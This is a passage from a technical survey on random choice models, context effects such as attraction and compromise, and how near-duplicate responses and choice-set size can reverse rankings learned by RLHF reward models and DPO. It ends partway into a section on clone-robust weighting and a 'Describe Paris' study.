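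Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, propose a related model, the attribute rule. The person first uses a logit-type formula to pick an attribute found in the choice set, then uses a second such formula to pick among the options that have it. In one of their examples, buses in three colours share a single attribute of weight 3, and a train has an attribute of weight 2. Each bus beats the train 60% of the time when only those two are available. When all four are available, the train gets 40% and each bus gets 20%. The train is therefore the most popular option in the full set, even though it loses to each bus in a direct comparison.

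Their second example shows that similarity doesn't always sort options into separate groups. Airline R flies to two destinations, S flies only to the first and T only to the second, so R competes with both S and T, but S and T don't compete with each other. Half of the travellers want to go to each destination, and none of them care which airline they use. Against S alone, R gets everyone going to the second destination and half of those going to the first, or 3/4 of all travellers. It also gets 3/4 against T alone. With all three available, R gets 1/2, but a logit model fitted to the pairs predicts 3/5. A response that answers both parts of a two-part question could be in the same position as R if two other responses each answer only one part.

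Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if replacing one with the other does not change the probability of choosing any of the remaining options. Two buses that look alike except for their colour may not be duplicates, since some people may care about the colour. For the same reason, shared text is an unreliable measure of whether two responses are duplicates. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem may differ only in a digit that makes one of them wrong, while two correct solutions may share almost no sentences and still be interchangeable to an annotator who only checks the result.

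The popularity of two responses does not show whether they are duplicates either. Blavatskyy proposes a model that keeps the Bradley–Terry formula for pairs but changes the formula for three options, so that the red bus takes passengers only from the blue one. The new formula uses only the options' values. If two options have exactly the same value and the third does not, the equal two always split a single share. That is right for two buses, but the formula would also make a joke and a recipe split a share if they were equally popular.

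### The attraction effect

In everything described so far, a new option can only take choices away from existing ones. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that a new option can also increase an existing option's share. The new option has to be dominated by one existing option but not the other, where "dominated" means worse in every respect. Suppose response A is thorough but long, and response B is short but leaves some things out. A third response, B′, leaves out more than B and is slightly longer, though still much shorter than A. B dominates B′, but A does not.

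According to the similarity effect, B′ should take its few choices mostly from B. Huber and colleagues found instead that adding an option like B′ can make people more likely to choose the option that dominates it. This is the attraction effect, and the added option is often called a decoy.

No random utility model can produce an attraction effect if the distribution of utilities stays the same when the choice set changes. Whenever B has the highest utility among A, B and B′, it also has the highest utility among A and B. Its probability in the larger set therefore can't exceed its probability in the smaller one, a condition known as regularity. This holds however the utilities are correlated. In the pets example, a higher correlation brings the share of "dog" back towards 1/2 but never above it. Nested logit, mixed logit and correlated probit can represent the similarity effect, but because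 they are random utility models, they can't represent the attraction effect.

One explanation starts from a finding by Noguchi and Stewart, cited in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019), that people repeatedly compare options in pairs, one attribute at a time. In these comparisons, B is better than B′ on both attributes, while A is better than B′ on only one.

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) derives an attraction effect from a rule that gives each option credit for its rank on every attribute. Without B′, A ranks first on completeness and second on brevity, and B does the reverse. If people attend equally to both attributes, A and B get equal credit. With B′, the order is A, B, B′ on completeness and B, B′, A on brevity. B is now first and second while A is first and last, so B gets more credit. The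 paper shows that a decoy can reverse the order of two existing options in this way. This is a weaker result than a rise in B's own share, because B can overtake A while both lose choices to the decoy.

### The compromise effect

In 1989, the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described a third effect, in which an option can gain when a new option makes it the middle one. For example, if annotators are wary of extremes, adding a 900-word response to a set with responses of 100 and 300 words may help the 300-word response against the 100-word one. If similarity is judged by length alone, the similarity effect would predict the opposite, because the new response is closer to the 300-word one.

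The compromise effect contradicts random utility models only if the middle option's own share rises. If the middle option loses less share than its rival, a random utility model with suitable correlations can reproduce the pattern.

The rule that Basu Mallik and colleagues use to produce an attraction effect cannot produce a compromise effect. When two attributes order three options in opposite ways, the middle option ranks second on both, and each extreme ranks first on one and last on the other. Credit falls in equal steps from one rank to the next, so all three options tie if people give both attributes equal attention. Otherwise, the extreme that ranks first on the attribute with more attention leads.

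### How well the effects hold up

Later experiments suggest that the attraction effect depends heavily on how the options are presented. It occurs when numbers describe the products, such as ratings of a toaster oven's durability and ease of cleaning. It usually disappears when people try the products, for instance by tasting the drinks they are choosing among. Even one attribute that people have to judge by eye can remove it, as experimenters found with hotel rooms that came with a price and a photograph. This is probably because people can easily see that one number is lower than another, but find it much harder to see that one taste or picture is worse than another in every respect.

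An annotator who reads several paragraphs of text is probably more like a person tasting drinks than one reading ratings of them. The attraction effect may therefore be rare in preference data, except when one response is an obviously worse copy of another. The failed replications of the attraction effect aren't evidence against the similarity effect, which only requires that some responses share features and that people's tastes differ.

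Researchers have also looked for violations of IIA outside the laboratory. In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* (2016), Benson, Kumar and Tomkins ran statistical tests on a variety of datasets to measure how often the property fails. Tomkins later summed up recent findings on whether it holds as "sometimes yes, sometimes no". One dataset in the paper records which type of Japanese restaurant people clicked on among the types in their search results. In another, the choice set is the last three genres a listener played on the music service Last.fm, and the choice is the genre they played next.

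These are real decisions, but nobody assigned the choice sets at random. People who see different search results may have searched for different things or in different places, so their odds of choosing one option over another could differ even if the other options on the screen had no influence. A set of recently played genres depends even more directly on the listener's taste. Such data can show that a single logit model does not fit the population, but they are weaker evidence about how one person's choices would change if that person saw a different set.

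In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander strongly reject IIA in two widely used datasets of how people in the San Francisco area travel to work and to the shops. They also study a task in which people pick which of three items is least like the other two. IIA is hardly plausible there because the answer depends on the whole set by design. For example, "dog" is the odd one out next to "cat" and "feline", but not next to "cat" and "bicycle". In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) note that classical models of a related task, choosing the item most similar to a target, still assume IIA, which makes the models simpler.

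### Scores that depend on the choice set

To find effects like these without deciding in advance which ones to look for, Seshadri and colleagues use their compromise between the ordinary and the universal logit model, in which each option can change the scores of the others. They call it the context-dependent random utility model, although it can violate regularity and so includes behaviour that no random utility model with a fixed distribution allows. Let $u_{yz}$ be the effect that the presence of $z$ has on the score of $y$. Then

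$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\exp\Big(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y} u_{yz}\Big)}{\sum_{y' \in S} \exp\Big(\sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y'} u_{y'z}\Big)}.$$

The pet example requires only two nonzero effects, with "cat" and "feline" each lowering the other's score by $\log 2$. In a choice between "dog" and "cat", both scores are zero, so the split is even. "Cat" and "feline" also split evenly, because both scores fall by the same amount. When all three are available, the exponentials of the scores are 1 for "dog" and 1/2 each for "cat" and "feline", so "dog" gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, as in Debreu's argument.

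A positive effect produces attraction. Suppose A and B both score 0, so they split the choices evenly when they are alone. Adding the decoy B′ raises B's score by 0.4, and B′ has a score of only −4. The exponentials of the scores for A, B and B′ are then 1, 1.49 and 0.02, and B's share rises from 50% to about 59%.

The added flexibility makes the model harder to estimate. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from choice sets of a single size can't determine the effects. In their example, three options are chosen 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. Under IIA, the first option must beat the second with probability 8/9 when the two are alone, but the context-dependent model allows any probability. If every annotator in a dataset sees exactly four responses, the estimated effects depend on additional assumptions, such as a preference for small effects. Observing every choice set of two different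 sizes is enough to determine the model, unless those sets are the pairs and the complete set of options.

The model has a separate parameter for every ordered pair of options, which is practical for a few ways of commuting but not for text responses that each appear once in the data. Seshadri and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by giving each option two short vectors, one for how it affects others and one for how others affect it, but they still have to learn both vectors for each option. Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018), in *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, instead train neural networks that compute the effects from the options' features, so the effects carry over to options that weren't in the training data. One network scores each option on its own, then adds the average effect of the other options on it. The other averages the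 representations of all the options, then scores each option given that average.

Networks that can score an option differently depending on the other options in the set reportedly predict better than methods that give each option a fixed score. It is hard to tell whether standard ranking datasets contain such context effects, so two of the test problems were designed to make the correct ranking depend on the set. The results show that these networks can learn context effects where they exist, but provide little evidence of how strong the effects are when people compare texts.

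A score that depends on the choice set also complicates training a policy. A user normally sees only one response, so there is no set from which to compute its score. Developers would have to supply one, such as the other responses the policy sampled for the same prompt, and a response's reward would then change with those samples.

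## Learning from one choice among three or more responses

For simplicity, most developers fit a logit model that gives each response one fixed score. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu and colleagues show that when annotators pick one response from a set that contains near-duplicates, the reward model can rank the less popular kind of answer first. Collecting more data of the same sort makes this mistake more certain.

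### Two types of annotator

The argument uses a population with two types of annotator and a pool of responses in two categories. Each type values all responses in its own category equally and places no value on those in the other. An annotator who sees several responses from their own category picks one of them at random.

Suppose that, in the earlier pet example, 60% of the annotators are cat lovers and 40% are dog lovers. When the choice set is "cat", "feline" and "dog", the cat lovers split evenly between the first two, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit model fits these shares exactly when the exponentials of the rewards are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4. "Dog" therefore gets the highest reward, by $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$, although most annotators prefer both other answers to it.

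Pairs give the right order. If annotators see only "feline" and "dog", 60% pick "feline", and the fitted reward of "feline" is higher by $\ln(3/2) \approx 0.41$. (A full ranking of all three would also record that cat lovers put both cat answers ahead of "dog".)

Checking the fit on the same sets of three would not reveal the problem, because the predicted shares are exactly right. The error arises when developers infer from the fitted rewards which of two answers people prefer. That inference would be correct under IIA, but here the odds of "dog" over "feline" are 4 to 3 in the set of three and 2 to 3 in the pair.

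The reversal can also happen when tastes are less absolute. Suppose each annotator chooses by a logit model that assigns a value of 4 to each answer of the preferred kind and 1 to the others. Each annotator then picks the preferred kind in 80% of mixed pairs, and "feline" beats "dog" with 56% of the votes. In the set of three, every answer gets exactly a third. If the value for the preferred kind is above 4, "dog" comes out ahead. At a value of 9, for instance, it gets 35.9% and the two cat answers get 32.1% each.

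The reversal requires the majority to be divided over which response is best. If all cat lovers thought "cat" was a better answer than "feline", the shares would be 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and "cat" would earn the highest reward. A reversal is therefore less likely when people agree on which of the majority's favourite responses is better, and the risk is greatest when those responses are about equally good.

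### The threshold

In practice the make-up of the choice set varies from one record to the next. Xu and colleagues assume that a base model samples the $K$ responses in each set independently, and that each is of the majority's kind with probability $\zeta$. The reward model assigns one reward to each category. Let $p$ be the share of annotators in the majority. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the trained policy ends up producing almost nothing but the minority's kind of response if $K$ is at least 3 and $p$ is less than

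$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

This expression is the average share of majority-type responses in mixed sets, which contain both types. Sets of only one type drop out because they give no information about the gap between the two rewards. A response drawn at random from the data is majority-type with probability $\zeta$. The probability that it is majority-type and comes from a set of only that type is $\zeta^K$, which leaves $\zeta - \zeta^K$ for majority-type responses from mixed sets. Dividing by the probability that a set is mixed gives $F$.

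The threshold arises because the best-fitting logit model predicts, on average, as many choices from each category as annotators actually made. If both categories had the same reward, the model would predict that annotators choose the majority's kind in proportion to its numbers, which is a share $F$ of the mixed sets. Annotators actually choose it in a share $p$. When $p$ is smaller than $F$, the model can match the actual share only if the majority's kind has the lower reward. A category therefore gets the higher reward when annotators choose it more often than its numbers would suggest, even if most of them prefer the other category.

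For $K = 2$ the numerator is $\zeta(1-\zeta)$ and the denominator is $2\zeta(1-\zeta)$, so $F$ is 1/2 whatever the base model produces. A majority is always above 1/2, and the order comes out right. (This protects reward models and DPO. The same paper describes two other training methods, inclusive learning and SLiC, that can fail even with pairs.) For $K = 3$ the numerator is $\zeta(1-\zeta)(1+\zeta)$ and the denominator $3\zeta(1-\zeta)$, which leaves

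$$F(\zeta) = \frac{1+\zeta}{3}.$$

As $K$ grows, the powers in the formula approach zero, so $F$ approaches $\zeta$. The table gives the share of annotators that the majority must exceed for the kind of response it prefers to receive the higher reward.

| Share of samples of the majority's kind | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
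| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

For any $K$ above 2, the threshold rises with $\zeta$, so a base model that already produces more of what most people like is more likely to cause the failure. If 95% of its samples are of the popular kind and annotators see ten at a time, even an 85% majority loses. This happens because the popular responses split the majority's votes, while an occasional unpopular response gets all the votes of the people who prefer it.

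The bias always favours whichever kind of response is scarcer in the sets. If the base model mostly produces what the minority wants, $F$ is below 1/2 and the majority's kind wins by too large a margin. Suppose one response of the majority's kind appears with three of the minority's. It gets 60% of the choices, and the other three split the remaining 40% equally. A logit model's estimate from these choices is that 82% of people would prefer the majority's response in a pair, when the true figure is 60%.

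### From the reward to the policy

DPO fails under the same condition. For larger choice sets, its loss uses each response's scaled log-ratio as the reward in the logit formula. Xu and colleagues show that a policy's DPO loss equals the ordinary reward-model loss of the corresponding rewards. Every policy corresponds to some set of rewards, so if a best-fitting reward exists, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the target of reinforcement learning on that reward. DPO therefore favors the same response, although it saves computation by leaving out the separate reward model.

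They also simulated both methods, with 60% of annotators in the majority and a base model that produces the majority's kind of response 80% of the time. The categories contain 10 and 100 distinct responses, and the results are averages over a hundred runs. With pairs and enough data, both methods consistently produced what the majority wants. With larger choice sets, they consistently produced what the minority wants. Sets of three are a borderline case here, since $F(0.8)$ is exactly 0.6. The theorem requires $p$ to be strictly below the threshold, so it guarantees failure only for sets of four or more.

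A collapse this complete also depends on how the paper weights the penalty for leaving the base model. The paper's weight on the reward grows with the size of the dataset while the penalty stays fixed, so with enough data any reward gap decides the outcome. Developers more often keep the ratio of the two weights constant. In the simulated population, sets of four give minority-type responses a reward advantage of about 0.30. With a constant $\beta$ of 1, the policy's share of majority-type responses would fall only from 80% to about 75%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it would fall to 17%. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns of the same effect for small errors in reward learning generally.

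### The Oppenheimer experiment

To test whether a real reward model would make the same mistake, Xu and colleagues built a dataset around one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly that he did not. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in a short sentence, while GPT-4 tended to add background, such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation and another 100 from each for testing.

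GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each query, it received a random instruction to choose either as someone who wants a concise answer (probability 0.3) or as someone who wants to learn more about the question (probability 0.7). It usually picked a GPT-3.5 answer under the first instruction and a GPT-4 answer under the second.

The experiment compared two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query in the first set offered one concise answer from GPT-3.5 and one informative answer from GPT-4. Every query in the second offered one concise answer and three informative ones from the same models. The simulated annotators chose an informative answer about 70% of the time in both sets, so the concise answer's share stayed at about 30%. Under IIA, tripling the number of informative answers would have reduced that share to 12.5%.

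The reward model was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Xu and colleagues trained it three times on each dataset, with different random seeds, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of one concise and one informative answer. After training on pairs, its scores matched the simulated annotator's choices on about 70% of the test pairs, and it almost always scored the informative answer higher. After training on sets of four, its scores matched the annotator's choices on less than 50% of the test pairs, and it tended to score the concise answer higher.

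The reward model's input does not indicate which instruction the annotator received, so the model's best possible accuracy is close to the 70% or so it would get by always favouring the informative answer. Always favouring the concise answer would give about 30%. An accuracy a little under 50% therefore means the model favoured the concise answer in somewhat more than half of the pairs.

The logit formula predicts a reversal of this kind. In the sets of four, the concise answer gets 0.3 of the choices and each informative answer gets 0.7/3, or about 0.233. The implied preference for the concise answer in a pair is

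$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7/3} = \frac{9}{16} \approx 56\%,$$

when the true figure is 30%. The corresponding reward gap is only $\ln(9/7) \approx 0.25$. Chance differences between individual answers can outweigh so small a gap, which may be why the model did not favour the concise answer every time.

The paper's illustration of this result is confusing and differs between versions of the text. In one version, an annotator picks the concise answer over a single informative one with probability 2/5, and Xu and colleagues write that under IIA the probability would rise to 2/3 with three informative answers. It would fall to 2/11, because odds of 2 to 3 against one informative answer become 2 to 9 against three. The figure of 2/3 is correct for the opposite inference, from a set of four to a pair. If the concise answer gets 2/5 of the choices in a set of four and the others get 1/5 each, a logit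 model predicts that the concise answer would win 2/3 of pairs. Another version has 3/5 falling to 1/3, which is correct, but the inference is still from a pair to a set of four, whereas the reward model in the experiment had to predict choices in pairs from choices in sets of four.

The experiment shows that the error predicted by the arithmetic also occurs in a pretrained network with a realistic training procedure. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference data contain the same error. Xu and colleagues say that other prompts led to similar results, but they report figures for only one. The two instructions create two types of annotator by design, but real people might care which of three informative answers they get.

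The mix of answers in each set matters just as much. With one concise and three informative answers, the fitted model ranks the concise answer first whenever fewer than 75% of annotators want an informative one, and the experiment used 70%. With only two informative answers, each would have had a share of 0.35, slightly ahead of the concise answer's 0.3. With two answers of each kind, each concise answer would have had a share of 0.15 and each informative answer 0.35, and the fitted model would have recovered the true 70%.

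### Choices from larger sets in practice

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with human annotators since Xu and colleagues presented it at a machine learning workshop in 2024. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already used the choose-one format in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They had people pick the best of four texts, usually sampled from a single policy, and fitted a reward model with the logit loss. They offered four texts to get more from the time annotators spent reading each prompt.

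The theorem predicts trouble in this setting, but the method worked well on simple tasks. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 choices to train a model to continue stories in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its descriptive texts to the original model's 86% of the time. This is probably because people mostly agree about whether a text sounds positive or descriptive. Still, on sentiment and one of the summarization tasks, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way choices. They attribute much of this disagreement to outputs that were hard to tell apart. Such disagreement adds noise to the rewards, but it doesn't come from groups having different favourites.

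For some tasks, they also kept collecting choices among the updated policy's responses during training. In the two-type population, this would partly correct the error. Once the policy mostly produces responses the minority prefers, the responses the majority prefers become scarce, and the next fit favours them. The policy might settle on a mixture or swing back and forth, depending on how far each round of training moves it.

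More recently, Tang and Feng trained language models on single choices from sets of five, using the same loss that appears in the theorem about DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this did better than DPO on pairs. The win rate was 35.6% against 32.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of technical prompts, and 48.1% against 40.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, though the two methods were almost equal on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length. These results don't contradict Xu and colleagues, because all the feedback came from a single reward model. Its scores are fixed, and there are no groups of raters with opposing preferences, so adding a near-duplicate of the highest-scoring response cannot make a lower-scoring one win.

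Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, contains more than 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four responses. Before collecting the dataset, the researchers examined how 21 language models responded to everyday prompts. When they sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one that leaned towards traditional values.

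Such sets are close to the worst case in the table. If responses were drawn independently, with the same probability of a traditional answer on every prompt, the 15% figure would mean that about 96% of samples are not traditional, and the threshold for sets of four would be 0.73. In a population of two types, a logit model would then rank traditional answers first even if 70% of people preferred the others.

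Real opinion is less sharply divided than that. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and scored the values people favoured, averaging over many prompts. The scores formed a single peak near the balanced position, with many people on each side. But averaging tends to produce a peak in the middle, so people may still divide into camps on particular prompts.

For the dataset, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write several responses together that represent diverse values, because annotators can't express a preference for something they never see. In tests on the everyday prompts, this raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%. Their reason was not IIA, but the method should also reduce vote splitting because it makes similar responses less likely to appear together. Some vote splitting may remain, since the first set in each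 conversation combined three of these responses with a default one from a Llama model, which could resemble any of them.

Larger sets of responses also come from ordinary use. Xu and colleagues mention systems that suggest several replies to a customer service agent and use the agent's pick as training data. The suggestions in these systems come from one model and are likely to be similar, and agents may well differ in what they want to send.

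### Splitting a choice into pairs

Pairwise comparisons give the right order in the two-type population, so Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice from a larger set into several pairs, in which the chosen response beats each of the others. They offer this as a heuristic that might be more robust but may have other flaws.

It would have made no difference in their own experiment. Out of every ten queries with one concise and three informative answers, annotators choose the concise answer three times, which produces nine pairs in which it beats an informative one. They choose an informative answer seven times, which produces seven pairs in which the concise answer loses. The chosen informative answer also beats the other two informative answers, but those pairs don't affect the comparison between the two kinds. The concise answer therefore wins 9 of its 16 pairs against informative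 answers, or 56%, as before.

The same holds when the make-up of the sets varies. In the average mixed set, choosing a response of the minority's kind produces wins over $KF$ responses of the majority's kind, and choosing one of the majority's kind produces wins over $K(1-F)$ of the minority's. The minority's kind thus wins more of the mixed pairs whenever $(1-p)F$ is greater than $p(1-F)$, which simplifies to the original threshold, $p < F$. An annotator who picks one of four responses has not compared every pair among them. For example, a cat lover who picks "cat" over "feline" and "dog" cannot record that "feline" would also have beaten "dog".

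*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, splits each four-way choice from Community Alignment into three pairs, matching the chosen response with each rejected one, to measure whether people favour responses that agree with them. In the English part of the data, 3,144 choices became 9,432 pairs. The chosen response agreed with the person more than the rejected one did in 16.5% of pairs and less in 15.7%, and the two did not differ in the rest.

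An almost even split like this can occur even when most people prefer agreement. Suppose 75% of annotators want an agreeable answer and three of the four responses are agreeable. Out of every four choices, three go to an agreeable response, and each counts as one win over the disagreeable response. The fourth goes to the disagreeable response and counts as three wins, one over each agreeable response. Agreeable and disagreeable responses therefore win three of these pairs each.

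Collecting only pairs from the start can hide how annotators' tastes differ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives this as a reason to collect choices among three responses. Choices from larger sets provide evidence that annotators' tastes differ, but a logit model with one reward per response wrongly treats it as evidence of a difference in quality.

Developers who know which responses are alike can balance the sets. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar in some of their model evaluations, where people chose among two texts from one model and two from another. If annotators care only about which model a text comes from, each model's share is then divided by the same number, and the logit fit recovers the true preference. For most prompts, though, nobody has sorted the responses into kinds.

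## Duplicates in data made of pairs

Pairs prevent vote splitting because each response is compared with only one other at a time. But near-duplicates can still change the rewards if they are in the pool of responses from which developers draw the pairs.

Each response's single score has to summarize how it did against many different opponents, and a duplicate changes the mix of opponents.

### Average win rate

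Suppose that developers draw both responses in each pair at random from the pool for one prompt, that they collect a great many comparisons, and that the reward model can give each response any score. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \text{ over } z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

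for every response $y$, where $z$ is an opponent drawn from the pool. The left-hand side is the average win rate of $y$ in the data, and the right-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts. For a given set of opponents, the right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher average win rate gets the higher reward. (A comparison between a response and its own copy counts as half a win.) Developers often add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, a form of regularization, to keep the rewards finite. It adds a positive multiple of $r(y)$ to the right-hand side, so the order stays the same.

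In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied this result to language models to study what a reward model learns when annotators' judgments depend on something missing from its input, such as who the annotator is. The result is much older. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces it to Ernst Zermelo, who assumed, like several later authors, that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Under that assumption, the pool of responses cannot affect their order, because a response with a higher true reward does better against every opponent. When annotators have different tastes, one response may do better than another against some opponents and worse against others, so the pool can change their order.

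Suppose that annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. These shares could come from people with consistent rankings: 40% with A > B > C, 15% with B > A > C, 25% with B > C > A and 20% with C > A > B. But the shares don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which the 60% and 80% would imply that A beats C 86% of the time.

The table gives each response's average win rate against the other responses in the pool. B′ and C′ are exact duplicates of B and C.

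| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.325 |
| A, B, B′, C | 0.583 | 0.567 | 0.283 |
| A, B, C, C′ | 0.567 | 0.667 | 0.383 |

Most annotators prefer A to B and A to C, but with one copy of each response, B has the highest average win rate and a fitted reward about 0.07 above A's. Adding one duplicate of B puts A first, about 0.05 above B. Fitting only the A–B comparisons would put A ahead by 0.41, which is far from both results.

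B leads in the first pool because its win rate against C is 25 percentage points higher than A's. Against A or B, A's win rate is 10 points higher than B's, again counting a response against itself as half a win. B therefore gets the higher reward only if C makes up more than 2/7 of the pool, or about 29%. C's share is 1/3 in the first pool but 1/4 once B has a duplicate, so A then gets the higher reward. A duplicate of A would have had the same effect. Anyone who wanted B to win could add more responses like C, even though few people would choose them.

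In the two-type population, pairs give the right order whatever the pool contains, because the kind of response the majority prefers beats every response of the other kind by the same margin. With three kinds of response, the contents of the pool can make the order wrong.

The pool also changes during training if developers keep sampling from the current policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* mentions this as a difference from elections, where the candidates are fixed. Suppose the policy starts out producing A, B and C equally often. The first fit favours B slightly and gives C a low reward, so training makes C rarer. Once C falls below 2/7 of the samples, a new round of comparisons favours A. Developers who still use the first reward model will keep pushing the policy towards B.

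All of this assumes that the network can adjust each reward freely, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) states the same condition for the result. In practice, the same weights produce every reward, which can cause other errors. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

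### Robustness to approximate clones

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a formal limit on how much the rewards should change when someone adds a near-duplicate. They represent each response as a vector of features, such as a language model's embedding of the text, and measure similarity by the distance between vectors. They allow annotators to have different rewards, but assume that each annotator's reward changes only gradually with the vector, so every annotator values two very close responses almost equally.

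Let $r$ be the rewards fitted to the original pool and $r'$ the rewards fitted after the addition of a new response $y'$. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that adding any $y'$ within $\varepsilon$ of some response $y$ in the pool gives

$$|r'(y) - r'(y')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z) - r(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the original pool.}$$

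The near-duplicate must get almost the same reward as the response it resembles, and no existing reward may change by more than a small amount. This is stricter than independence of clones in voting theory, which constrains only which candidate wins. The definition applies to datasets in which the observed preference share for each pair equals the population share. With fewer comparisons, judgments of $y'$ are also new evidence about $y$, so the rewards ought to change.

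Developers can easily merge the data for exact duplicates before fitting. But language models seldom produce the same long answer twice, and a merged dataset can still contain close paraphrases.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard regularized Bradley–Terry fit is not robust in this sense. Their example has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and three types of annotator, each choosing by a Bradley–Terry model. The first type, 40% of the population, assigns the responses values of 100, 10 and 1, respectively. The second type, 30%, assigns 10, 1 and 100, and the third, 30%, assigns 1, 100 and 10. Across the population, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time.

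Each response's win rates, including a tie with itself, add up to 1.59 for $a$, 1.50 for $b$ and 1.41 for $c$, so $a$ gets the highest reward. Adding an exact duplicate of $c$ raises the totals to 2.04, 2.14 and 1.91, which puts $b$ on top. The duplicate adds more to the total of $b$, which usually beats $c$, than to that of $a$, which usually loses to $c$. Since an exact duplicate is at distance zero, no choice of $\varepsilon$ can prevent the change. The majority preferences in this example form a cycle, but the ranking also reverses in the earlier example with A, B and C, which has no cycle.

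### Weighting responses by the space around them

To make the fit robust, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They first choose a space of possible responses, then set the weight $w(y)$ to the fraction of that space that is closer to $y$ than to any other response in the pool. The new loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses:

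$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \text{ over } z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularization. If the responses are spread evenly, all weights are equal and the result matches the standard fit.

Suppose the space is the unit square, with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Dividing the square into the regions nearest to each response, a Voronoi diagram, gives weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the last response at (0.9, 1) hardly changes the weights of the first two, which fall to 0.34 and about 0.24. The weight of the response at (1, 1) falls to 0.025, and the new one gets about 0.395. This uneven division does little harm, because the two responses have nearly the same win rates and only their combined weight matters much to the others. That combined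 weight rises from 0.375 to 0.42, and the increase shrinks to zero as the new response moves closer to the corner.

Procaccia and colleagues prove in three steps that the weighted fit is robust. They first adjust the weights to account for the new response, changing each weight by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Next, they split the original response into two exact copies that share its weight, which leaves every reward unchanged. Finally, they let the win rates of one copy differ slightly from those of the other. The first and last steps change the loss by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Because regularization makes the loss curve upwards around its minimum, the best-fitting rewards move by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

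The weighted fit ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent counted according to its weight. It can also be seen as an estimate of what the standard fit would give if the pool contained every possible response, with each missing response represented by the nearest one in the pool.

But stable rewards can still favour the wrong response. If A, B and C in the earlier example each have a weight of 1/3, B ranks first even though most annotators prefer A. Adding B′ splits B's weight and preserves this result. If C's region covered less than 2/7 of the space, A would rank first instead. The order can therefore depend on how much of the space lies near an unpopular response, which has little to do with what annotators want. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also notes that the guarantee depends on developers' choice of embedding, distance measure and space.

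Text embeddings may also violate the assumption that nearby responses have similar rewards, as with the earlier example of two arithmetic solutions that differ in only one digit.

No weighting method can recover the average reward across annotators in every population. Procaccia and colleagues show this with only two responses. In one population, every annotator values $b$ above $a$ by about 0.69, so $b$ wins two thirds of the comparisons. In another, half of the annotators value $b$ above $a$ by 6.9, and the other half value $a$ above $b$ by about 0.69. Again $b$ wins two thirds of the comparisons, but its average advantage is about 3.1. A method that uses only these comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, and the gap between the two averages can be arbitrarily large.

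### The "Describe Paris" study

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the two fits on text. They used the language model gpt-4o-mini both to write short descriptions of Paris, each about food, art or romance, and to simulate the annotators. For each comparison, they picked two topics at random, sometimes the same one twice, and generated a new description for each. They then told the model which topics the annotator liked and asked it to choose.

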